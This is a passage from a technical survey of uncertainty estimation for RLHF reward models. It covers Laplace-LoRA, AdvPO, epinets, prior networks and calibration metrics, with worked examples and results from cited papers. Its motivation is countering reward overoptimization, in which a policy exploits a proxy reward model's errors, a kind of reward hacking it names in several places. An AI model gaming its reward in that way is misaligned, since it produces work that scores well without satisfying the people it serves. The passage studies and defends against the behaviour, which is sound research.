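Researchers working on other kinds of models call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it in models that put a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model based on similarity to the training data, on top of a learned feature extractor. An unconstrained extractor can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, and the Gaussian process then assigns high confidence to the unfamiliar inputs. The training objective encourages this. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), networks trained to discriminate between labels can discard much of their input, because spurious shortcuts may improve their performance on the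 training distribution. It is then impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from the high-level features.

This complicates the finding that fixed-backbone methods work much better on a backbone already trained as a reward model. The reward-model backbones in *RewardUQ* were trained on about 26 million preference pairs, which presumably made their features better at predicting preferences. The same training could also have removed distinctions that weren't needed to predict those preferences. *RewardUQ* tested its uncertainty estimates on a fixed benchmark, not on responses optimized against the reward model, where lost distinctions would matter most.

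### Laplace-LoRA

Treating more of the network as uncertain can reduce the blind spot. Laplace-LoRA does this by applying the Laplace approximation to the trained LoRA adapters, which are in many layers of the backbone. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) used it for reward models.

The score is no longer a linear function of the uncertain weights, so a Gaussian over the weights does not directly give a Gaussian over scores. The method therefore approximates the network by a straight line around the trained adapter weights θ̂:

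r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

The vector g is the gradient of the score, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each adapter weight. The variance of the score is then

Λ(x, y) = gᵀH⁻¹g

If only the head is uncertain, g equals z and this becomes the last-layer formula. (The alternative would be to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the real network with each draw. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier findings that the linear version predicts better.)

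Gradients with respect to the adapters depend on the activations in earlier layers, so two responses with the same final feature vector can have different gradients and different uncertainties. If the activations in the earlier layers are also alike, the uncertainty estimate still cannot distinguish the responses.

Covering more weights takes more memory and computation. A full Hessian over the 16.8 million weights of a rank-16 adapter set would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, so Laplace-LoRA relies on further approximations to H. Each response also needs its own gradient. Ono and colleagues considered using gradients over all of a reward model's weights during reinforcement learning but found them infeasible to compute for larger models.

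Yang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia reward model, the proxy, on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They then drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Best-of-n over all 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 by the usual formula. For smaller n, they reused the same responses. After sorting the N = 12,500 responses by proxy score, they could average over every possible subset of size n, because the response with the i-th lowest score is the highest-scoring one in a subset with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

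They tried two penalized scores, with k setting the strength:

standard-deviation penalty: r − k√Λ

variance penalty: r − kΛ

The choice between penalizing the standard deviation and penalizing the variance matters most when uncertainty varies widely between responses. A response with a standard deviation of 1 receives ten times the standard-deviation penalty of a response with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a hundred times the variance penalty. The variance penalty can therefore strongly discourage unfamiliar responses while barely affecting familiar ones.

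With a single unpenalized reward model, the gold score fell at large n. Either penalty gave considerably better results, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, mainly at lower KL divergence. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model, and an ensemble with Laplace-LoRA on each member did better still. Yang and colleagues plot these results without stating the size of the gains, and their 70-million-parameter reward model is very small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can work than of how much it would help a large model.

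The formula for combining the members can also understate uncertainty. It calculates the variance of the mean score of k members as (1/k²) Σ Λᵢ, which assumes that their errors are independent. Five members with a standard deviation of 1 each would have a joint standard deviation of 0.45, even if all five had learned the same mistake. The formula also ignores disagreement between the members' scores. If two members scored a response 5 and −5, each with a small Λ, the response would receive almost no penalty.

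Even if Laplace-LoRA is well calibrated on familiar data, it may not recognize unfamiliar responses. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian adapters with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw outputs by one constant. Temperature scaling was often competitive on the question-answering tests that most earlier work had used. They attribute this partly to tests on which fine-tuning hardly improved the pretrained model, leaving little for a Bayesian method to do except calibrate it. The models were not reward models, but temperature scaling cannot identify unfamiliar inputs, so its results show that a method can do well on these tests without that ability.

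### AdvPO: a lightweight estimate with an adversary

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, return to the last layer. They argue that pretraining makes the features general, while the head learns only from the preference data and so is the likelier source of error. Their uncertainty estimate is

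U(x, y) = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ zzᵀ

where the sum runs over both responses in every training pair. The estimate works with any finished reward model as long as its training data are available. A developer computes M⁻¹ once, and each response then takes about 16.8 million multiplications for 4,096 features, a tiny fraction of the work of scoring it.

Their theorem shows that the gap between the predicted and true rewards is, with high probability, at most U plus a constant. It assumes an infinitely wide network, and its value of b depends on quantities that are hard to know in advance, so in practice they chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15.

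M resembles H but sums the features themselves instead of their differences. Suppose there are 100 training pairs, each with one response at (1, 1) and one at (0, 1). With λ = 1 and b = 1, U gives a new response at (0, 1) an uncertainty of 0.1, because every training response had the second feature. A Hessian built from differences, without weighting factors, gives it an uncertainty of 1, because the second feature was the same for both responses in every pair, so the comparisons provide no information about its effect on the score. U therefore measures how familiar a response's features are, which can differ from how well the comparisons determine its score.

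Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the estimate on 7-billion-parameter reward models with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and switched off the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. U rose during training along with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The uncertainty estimate from a Gaussian process on the same features also followed the gap, but on Reddit summaries it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the two scores still agreed. Because both U and the gap grow over a training run, their rising together is weaker evidence of how well U separates reliable from unreliable responses at any one step.

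Instead of subtracting a penalty from each response's score, their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), searches for the plausible reward function under which the policy as a whole looks worst. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Before the KL penalty, the policy maximizes

min over φ of φ · g, subject to (φ − θ̂)ᵀM(φ − θ̂) ≤ b²

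The constraint keeps the adversary's weights φ close to the trained weights θ̂ wherever the data cover the features well. The minimum has a closed form:

θ̂ · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO therefore penalizes the uncertainty of the average, which is never larger than the average of the uncertainties that a per-response penalty subtracts. Suppose M = diag(100, 1) and b = 1, and that, relative to the references, half the policy's responses have features (0, 1) and the other half (0, −1). Each response has an uncertainty of 1, so the per-response penalty averages 1. But the average feature vector, g, is zero, so AdvPO applies no penalty. An error in the second weight that made one half worse than predicted would make the other half better by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the average. If the policy shifted toward (0, 1), g would become nonzero and AdvPO would apply a penalty.

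Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from the Anthropic HH assistant dialogues and 100 Reddit posts from TL;DR. They used PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as a baseline. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it called a tie.

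| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| PPO with U subtracted from each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries came from the reference responses. Adding them to ordinary PPO cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and with 100 prompts the standard error of the 16-point lead is almost 10 points. The evidence for penalizing the policy as a whole, rather than each response separately, is clearer, although only AdvPO had the references in that comparison.

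Ono and colleagues retested AdvPO in 2026 and found that its benefit depended on the model. They measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's output to a human-written reference. For summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, AdvPO raised the rate from 21% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 47%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered the rate from 67% to 58%, and with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, both methods reached 90%. Although calculating U takes little compute, each AdvPO training step took about 45–53% longer. Ono and colleagues also note that developers who use someone else's reward model often lack the data to build M.

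They object, too, that a single adversary applies the same direction of doubt to all responses and so cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones. Their alternative, SignCert-PO, gives each response its own adversary and reduces the influence of responses whose advantage would change sign under a small change in the head's weights. The size of the necessary change is

Δ = |A| / ‖z − z̄‖

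This is |A|/s with H replaced by the identity matrix. SignCert-PO therefore ignores which features the comparisons covered, and in the two-feature example it would treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally uncertain. It still had a higher win rate than AdvPO in all six settings tested, by 1 to 13 points. The two methods differ in more than the matrix, and some of the margins are within the noise, but the result raises doubts about how much of AdvPO's benefit comes from its record of the training data.

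### Learning the uncertainty during training

The methods described so far estimate the uncertainty of a reward model that has already been trained. Two models from 2026 instead learn a distribution during training by variational inference, which trains a network to output the member of a tractable family of distributions that is closest to the posterior.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes both parts of the score θ · z random, whereas a Bayesian last layer makes only the weights random. Each response has a random feature vector, which represents ambiguity in human preferences, or aleatoric uncertainty. The random last-layer weights are shared by all responses and represent what the model has not learned.

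Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the distribution on the preference probability itself. Their variational in-context reward model reads N example comparisons along with the prompt and response, and infers from them which standard to apply. Its head outputs two numbers for each response, a utility v and a confidence s. For a pair, these define

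μ = σ(v − v′)

τ = softplus(s) + softplus(s′) + 1

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) keeps the confidence positive. The model's belief about the probability that people prefer y is a Beta distribution with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1). A pair with μ = 0.5 and τ = 2 has a uniform distribution, so any probability is equally plausible. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 99 the standard deviation is 0.05, and the model is confident that people are split.

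The loss rewards a high probability for the labeler's choice and adds a penalty of λ/N times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Hong and colleagues prove that for any one training pair the loss has a unique minimum at

τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1 and N = 8 examples, the best values are τ = 82 and μ = 0.988, so the penalty keeps the model from pushing probabilities to 1. But the best τ depends only on N and λ. If labelers split 60 to 40 on a pair, the best μ moves toward 0.6 while the best τ stays at 82. The loss does not directly train the model to be less confident about unfamiliar responses, so any such behavior has to come from how the network generalizes.

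The experiments mostly test how well the model follows its examples. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model trained on the same preference data, with a backbone twice the size, scored 70.2% without examples. When Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the examples, the share of answers that followed the reversed preference stayed close to that fraction, with an average error of 0.076 for 64 examples. In a separate test with 32 examples, the KL penalty reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.10.

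Hong and colleagues used softplus(s) × v, the confidence times the score, as the reward for reinforcement learning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this reward reached 53.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with the conventional reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked the final answers. With λ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the result was 50.2%. Hong and colleagues call this reward a heuristic. The zero of v is arbitrary, but adding a constant to every v would change the products and could change which response gets the higher reward. Low confidence also moves a negative score toward zero, so a response with a bad score gets a higher reward when the model is less sure about it.

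## What is an epistemic neural network, and how does it serve a reward model?

An epistemic neural network takes a random input z, called the epistemic index, along with its ordinary input. In a reward model, the score for a response y to a prompt x becomes r(x, y, z). Each value of z gives a complete reward function, and different values give different functions that fit the comparisons. The spread of scores over many draws of z estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) defines such a network by its architecture and a reference distribution from which z is drawn.

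An ordinary ensemble of k reward models is the special case in which z is a whole number from 1 to k, each equally likely, and r(x, y, z) is the score from member z. In Monte Carlo dropout, z is the pattern of zeroed units. The Bayesian last layer also fits the definition. If φ is the backbone's feature vector and z a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then

r(x, y, z) = (θ̂ + H^(−1/2) z) · φ

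has the same mean and variance as the Laplace approximation. The definition doesn't require z to select a set of weights, though, and this freedom allows cheaper designs.

### Two models that agree on every single comparison

Most tests of a classifier look at one prediction at a time, which statisticians call a marginal prediction. A joint prediction gives the probability of a whole combination of labels. For labels Y₁ to Y_n, an epistemic network computes it by holding z fixed across all the inputs, multiplying the probabilities, and only then averaging over z:

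P(Y₁, …, Y_n) = E_z[P(Y₁|z) × … × P(Y_n|z)]

Suppose two comparisons, A and B, each pair a long answer with a short one. In the first model below, the index z makes no difference. In the second, the reward function favors long answers for half the values of z and short answers for the other half.

| | Index makes no difference | Index matters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that people prefer the long answer, for half the values of z | 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.9 on A, 0.9 on B |
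| The same, for the other half | 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.1 on A, 0.1 on B |
| Average probability | 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B |
| Long answer wins both | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Short answer wins both | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One win each | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Long answer wins B, given that it won A | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Tests that score one prediction at a time cannot distinguish these models. But one label on A would largely determine the second model's prediction for B, and would leave the first model's unchanged. If a policy wrote long answers to ten such prompts, the first model would predict that people like about half of them, and the second would predict that people like either nearly all or almost none.

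The epistemic variance Var(p) from the first section is the smallest case of a joint prediction. If two labelers judge the same pair, the covariance between their choices under the model is exactly Var(p), which is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 for the second model. The shared index also shows that A and B depend on the same unknown fact, which a separate error bar for each comparison would not show.

Osband and colleagues prove that good marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than chance. In their construction, ten binary labels always share the same value, and the two values are equally likely. An agent guesses all ten labels and earns 1 if exactly half the guesses are right. The reward shrinks as the split becomes more uneven, reaching 0 if all the guesses are right or all are wrong. Guessing each value five times therefore guarantees a reward of 1. A model with perfect marginal predictions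 that treats the labels as independent assigns every set of guesses the same expected reward, 0.9, so an agent relying on it has no reason to avoid guessing the same value ten times, which earns 0. Good joint predictions, however, guarantee good decisions. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from relying on the model is at most √(2D), where D is the expected KL divergence between the ideal joint prediction and the model's.

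### Inside an epinet

The epinet is Osband and colleagues' own design for an epistemic network. It is a small network that a developer adds to an existing model, which may already be fully trained. For a reward model, the combined score would be

r(x, y, z) = μ(x, y) + g(φ, z) + h(φ, z)

The base model processes the prompt and response once, producing its usual score μ and a feature vector φ. The epinet takes φ and a randomly drawn vector z as inputs. Its trainable part, g, is a small network that outputs a vector the same length as z and takes the dot product of the two. The other part, the prior network h, often has the same form, but its weights are random and never change.

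A stop-gradient between the backbone and the epinet treats φ as a constant during backpropagation, so gradients through the epinet update only the epinet's weights. Osband and colleagues found that models trained this way more reliably did well on new data. The developer can keep training the base model through μ or freeze it.

The base model does not take z as an input, so one backbone pass is enough for any number of draws. For the 7-billion-parameter backbone with 4,096 features from the earlier count, an epinet with a ten-number index and two hidden layers of 50 units has about 208,000 parameters in each of its trainable and prior networks. A thousand draws of z take roughly 0.4 billion multiplications, against about 3.5 trillion for the backbone's pass over a 500-token text. An ensemble of small heads also needs only one backbone pass, but it has a fixed number of members and each one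 adds parameters, while an epinet uses the same weights for every z.

### What the prior network contributes

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced the prior network, adding a different fixed random network to each member of an ensemble. The added networks were meant for cases where the data alone would not make the members' predictions differ. For example, if an agent has never received a reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited.

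A linear example shows how the prior network prevents this. Suppose z is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the backbone has two features, a and b. The prior network computes z(0.5a + 0.5b). The trainable network computes z(η₁a + η₂b), where η₁ and η₂ start at zero. In every training pair, the two responses differ in a and have the same b.

At first, the reward difference between the two responses varies with z. Because the preference loss is convex, a varying difference has a higher average loss than a constant difference with the same mean. Training therefore moves η₁ toward −0.5, the value that cancels the prior network's dependence on a. The data don't change η₂, so if a new response has b = 2 and its rival has b = 0, their reward difference still varies with z, with a standard deviation of 1. The prior network makes rewards vary with z everywhere, and the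 trainable network learns to remove that variation where there are data.

This is close to the method in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which pulls each head toward its own random starting weights. Osband and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent for linear models, but the fixed network worked much better in their deep reinforcement-learning experiments. They suggest that this is partly because a network's starting weights also affect how well it trains, so it helps to have something else represent the prior.

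The data can't be used to check the choice of scale for the prior network. Doubling the scale in the example would double the spread on b. In Osband and colleagues' experiments, joint predictions got worse when the scale was too large. On synthetic problems, they also got worse when it was too small. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet to learn cautious policies from recorded data. It treats the prior network as a statement of the decision maker's beliefs where data are sparse, although random weights are an odd way to state a belief about human preferences.

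### Training on comparisons

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, give a loss for an epistemic reward model:

loss = E_z[Σ −log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] + λ‖θ − θ⁰‖

The sum runs over the comparisons, θ denotes the trainable weights, and θ⁰ denotes their random starting values. In practice, each training step draws a few values of z and averages the loss over them. The penalty again pulls the weights toward their starting values, although the version in *RewardUQ* squares the distance.

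Both responses in a pair must get the same z, because the loss compares two scores from one reward function. Each function can also add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. A prior network makes this likely, because training on comparisons doesn't correct an offset that both responses share. The scores therefore need centering, as they do with ensembles.

The loss also adds no random noise to the labels, though the theory calls for it. Osband and colleagues proved that ensemble members with random priors are exact draws from the Bayesian posterior if the model is linear, the noise is Gaussian and each member fits its own noisy copy of the labels. Osband and colleagues later proved a similar result for linear epinets as the index dimension grows.

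The noise matters because labels are uncertain even where there are many of them. Suppose an ensemble estimates one number from 99 measurements, and both the prior and the measurement error have a standard deviation of 1. The correct posterior standard deviation is 0.1. If the members have different priors but fit the same 99 measurements, the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.01.

People often disagree about which response is better, so a reward model trained this way could be overconfident on familiar kinds of responses. One remedy is to leave out a random part of the data for each z, a form of bootstrapping that Osband and colleagues suggest for noisy labels. This may not help much in practice, since Gleave and Irving saw no clear benefit from bootstrapping in their reward-model ensembles.

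### The tests on images and text

Osband and colleagues tested the epinet mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They froze trained ResNet classifiers of four sizes and added epinets with a 30-number index z and one hidden layer of 50 units. The prior also included small random networks that took the image itself as input, so the prior did not depend entirely on the classifier's features. They compared the average predictions over 1,000 draws of z with those of ensembles of up to 100 separately trained classifiers.

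The epinet hardly changed the accuracy of single predictions, but its joint predictions were much better than those of the 100-member ensemble. It also beat a 100-member ensemble on synthetic classification problems. In both cases, the whole model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member.

The ImageNet result depends on how they measured joint predictions. Labels of randomly chosen photographs are almost independent, so a joint prediction over ten of them would reveal little. They therefore built each batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from two photographs. The epinet kept its large lead when they randomly cropped and flipped the repeated photographs.

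But a photograph's label is the same every time, so a model scores better on this test if it treats all its uncertainty as something one label would resolve. If ten labels for one input are identical, the joint log loss is 6.9 for a model that gives that label a probability of 0.5 at every index, and 1.7 for one that gives it 0.9 at half the indices and 0.1 at the other half. With human preferences, some of the uncertainty comes from real disagreement, and a model would have to distinguish this from uncertainty that more labels would resolve. The ImageNet ensembles also had no prior networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the epinet's architecture.

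In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) applied the epinet to text. They used BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, and the eight classification tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The epinet had a ten-number index, z, and hidden layers of 50 units. At each training step, the program drew 40 random examples without their labels, selected the four whose predicted class probabilities varied most with z, and trained on those. On average across the tasks, the model needed half as many labels to match an ordinary BERT trained on all the data. The comparison was demanding because they tuned the ordinary model's settings separately for each amount of data and chose its best stopping point in hindsight.

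The gain came from how the examples were selected. With random selection, the epinet model did much worse and on many tasks never matched the ordinary model's final accuracy. An ordinary BERT trained on the examples where its predictions were most uncertain also fell short of that accuracy on MNLI, the largest task. The epinet model exceeded that accuracy on MNLI even when the selection used its average predictions, but it did better still when the selection used how much its predictions varied with z. Selecting examples with ensembles or dropout also saved a significant number of labels but took far more computation. The study is therefore better evidence for using epistemic uncertainty than for using an epinet in particular.

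It is also only indirect evidence about reward models. Osband and colleagues describe the MNLI labels as free of noise, unlike human preferences. The later reward models that use epistemic networks to choose comparisons have ensembles of small heads instead of epinets (Dwaracherla and colleagues; Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*).

### Do these networks recognize unfamiliar responses?

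One objection to epistemic networks is that they do not measure how far an input is from the training data. The trainable part learns to cancel the prior network on the training examples, but may also cancel it on other inputs. In the linear example, training on pairs whose responses differ slightly in the value of a would also remove the disagreement about responses that differ enormously in that value.

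In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested a ten-member ensemble and an epistemic network with an ordinary random prior network on a small regression task with separate clusters of training points. Both lost their uncertainty in the gaps between clusters. The random prior was nearly a straight line over the whole range, so a correction that cancelled it at the clusters also cancelled it in between.

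Image classifiers also had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the ImageNet epinets on photographs of objects outside the training classes. The epinets detected these photographs better than single networks or ensembles did, but not much better than random guessing. The single networks and ensembles were more confident about the unfamiliar photographs than about familiar ones. The detection score was the highest class probability after averaging over z, so the test did not directly measure whether the spread over z was larger for unfamiliar photographs. Still, Lu and colleagues concluded that the epinet needs a stronger prior.

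Some methods make a single network sensitive to the distance between inputs, for example by constraining it so that different inputs keep different features. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, cites comparisons in which these networks matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, when Osband and colleagues tested one of these methods on ImageNet, its joint predictions were worse than those of a ten-member ensemble.

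Defenders can answer that distance from the training data is the wrong thing to measure. Osband and colleagues showed that even in a linear problem, the rarity of an input can be a poor guide to uncertainty about its value. Suppose people's liking for an answer rises linearly with its length, and all the training comparisons are between answers of about 100 words and answers of about 500. A 300-word answer is unlike any of them, but the comparisons determine the slope, and the slope determines how much more people like that answer than a 100-word one.

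This reply depends on the assumed pattern holding. If the linear trend breaks down at 2,000 words, an epistemic network that extends it will give a 2,000-word answer the wrong reward with low uncertainty. Overoptimization produces this kind of answer, which a distance measure would at least flag as unusual.

Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement can also move in opposite directions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained directly on preferences, varying the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. As the penalty grew, responses moved closer to the average of the reward model's training examples, but disagreement in a reward-model ensemble increased. Distance from an average is a crude measure, because a response can be near the average of two clusters and far from both. The result therefore doesn't settle which signal is more useful.

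A developer can also build distance into the prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ordinary random network with a sum of m cosine waves:

h(φ, z) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωⱼ · φ + bⱼ)

Each z has its own random frequencies ωⱼ and phases bⱼ. With suitable frequencies, the correlation between the prior's values at two points a distance d apart is about exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the developer chooses the length ℓ. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ, so canceling the prior at one point gives almost no information about its value far away. In the regression task, this prior preserved uncertainty in the gaps, and the uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

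The tests covered regression and simulated control. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that such simple smoothness assumptions may become limiting with learned representations. For a reward model, the distance would be between feature vectors from the backbone, so an epinet that takes only those features as input has the same limitation as a Bayesian last layer.

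## How well do the uncertainty estimates track the model's actual errors?

A useful uncertainty estimate is high where the reward model is wrong and low where it is right. Papers on reward models often report instead that the predicted probabilities, or the bounds around them, match observed frequencies on average. An estimate can pass both tests without showing which scores are wrong.

### Calibrated probabilities

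Preference probabilities are calibrated if people choose the first response in 70% of the pairs to which the model gives 0.7, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts n predictions into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) |f_m − p_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, p_m their average probability, and f_m the share of cases in which people chose the first response. If a dataset always lists the chosen response first, f_m is 1 in every bin whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a flipped copy of each pair with the opposite label.

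Suppose a model gives its favored response a probability of 0.7 in each of 1,000 pairs. It is correct on 90% of the 500 familiar pairs and 50% of the 500 unfamiliar ones, or 70% overall. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because its underconfidence on the familiar pairs cancels its overconfidence on the unfamiliar ones within the same bin. Yet it does no better than chance on the unfamiliar pairs, and its probabilities don't distinguish them from the familiar ones.

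ECE is also easy to lower without learning anything about individual errors. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real users' conversations, converts the lead of one response over the other into a confidence, σ(a × lead + b). Fitting a and b on half of a benchmark gave an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. When a is positive, this conversion keeps the pairs in the same order, so it can't improve the model's ranking of them by likely error.

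Differences in ECE are hard to interpret because models with lower ECE are often more accurate too. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a general-purpose language model had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70% on RewardBench, a standard test made of pairs with a known better response. A trained reward model of the same size had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 91%.

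### Calibrated bounds

With an interval of r ± βu around each score, where the developer chooses β, a reward model also has a lower and an upper bound on each preference probability. To test these bounds, *RewardUQ* sorts predictions by lower bound and computes the expected bound calibration error (EBCE):

EBCE = Σ (n_m/n) max(l_m − f_m, 0)

Here l_m is the average lower bound in bin m. The flipped pairs make the error for upper bounds identical.

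EBCE penalizes only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give an EBCE of zero. A model with no intervals, whose bounds both equal its prediction, has an EBCE of half its ECE, because overestimates and underestimates balance on the flipped data. A low EBCE therefore doesn't show that the intervals are informative.

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set intervals wide enough to guarantee that they contain, say, 90% of the true ratings. But the basic guarantee holds only on average across responses. If one response in ten is unusual, the intervals could contain the true rating for 95% of ordinary responses but only 45% of unusual ones, and the average would still be 90%.

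Pan and colleagues tried to get closer to 90% for each kind of response. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating, and the intervals widen where the quantiles lie far apart. They compared this method with other conformal methods on the measure they used for dropout and ensembles, the squared error on the least uncertain half of the test examples:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
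|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average, but its basic form gives every interval the same width, and here it did little better than picking examples at random. The quantile-based methods did better, though part of the gain may come from better predictions. Pan and colleagues warn that their intervals may become unreliable as the policy's responses become less like the held-out examples.

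### Gleave and Irving's two experiments

Gleave and Irving tested the ensemble's disagreement directly in 2022, first by using it to choose data. They took 92,858 human comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project and hid the labels. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, up to a total of 4,096. The reward models were bootstrapped fine-tunes of one 417-million-parameter language model. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing:

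- at random
- the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5
- the pair with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member (Thompson sampling)
- the pair on which the members' probabilities varied most

Over five training runs, no method of choosing pairs to label produced a significantly more accurate model than random choice. This was also true after 1,024 labels, and on a separate set of news summaries. Yet the predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the model trained on the full dataset. Gleave and Irving suspected that choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 had mostly found pairs on which people disagree, where one more label adds little information. That doesn't explain why choosing pairs by the ensemble members' disagreement didn't help either.

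They considered three possible reasons: the uncertainty estimates were poor, the rule for turning them into choices was poor, or the pairs were all about equally informative. To test the estimates alone, they replaced the human labelers with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full dataset. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. Since they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could measure each ensemble's error without label noise, as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

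The rank correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Larger models did modestly better. Gleave and Irving calculated that even the best result explained only about 13% of the variation in error, and they concluded that the first experiment failed largely because the estimates were poor. They thought the selection rule was probably not the cause, since a similar rule had helped in about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks in earlier work. They couldn't rule out that random choice is hard to beat on summarization, which is a narrow task.

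They suggested that the estimates were poor because the members all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members alike. This explanation was a conjecture, as neither experiment included separately pretrained members. It is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' later finding that pretrain ensembles generalize better.

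A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the estimates than it seems, however, because an uncertainty estimate predicts the typical size of an error, and the actual error still varies by chance. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the pairs and 2 on the other half. An estimate that gave exactly those values would have a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the size of the actual errors. If the standard deviations were 1 and 10, the correlation would be 0.76.

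A low correlation can mean that the estimate is poor, or that the true uncertainty hardly differs between pairs, in which case the pairs would also be about equally informative. The oracle experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The improvement with more members shows that the small ensembles fell short of what was achievable, but some of that shortfall is sampling noise. For normally distributed scores, a variance calculated from 3 members has a standard error as large as the true variance, compared with 22% of the true variance for 42 members.

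### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* (2026) is a much broader comparison, covering four of the designs described earlier: 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 patterns, and a Bayesian linear head. The backbones were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The adapters and dropout took too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters.

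The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 and kept the best of those remaining. They also trained the models on two other datasets, with 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all the models on RewardBench.

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate (CF) the share on which it is confident and wrong. With w as the accuracy, the ranking score combines them:

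RS = CT / [w + α(1 − w)] − CF / [(1 − w) + αw]

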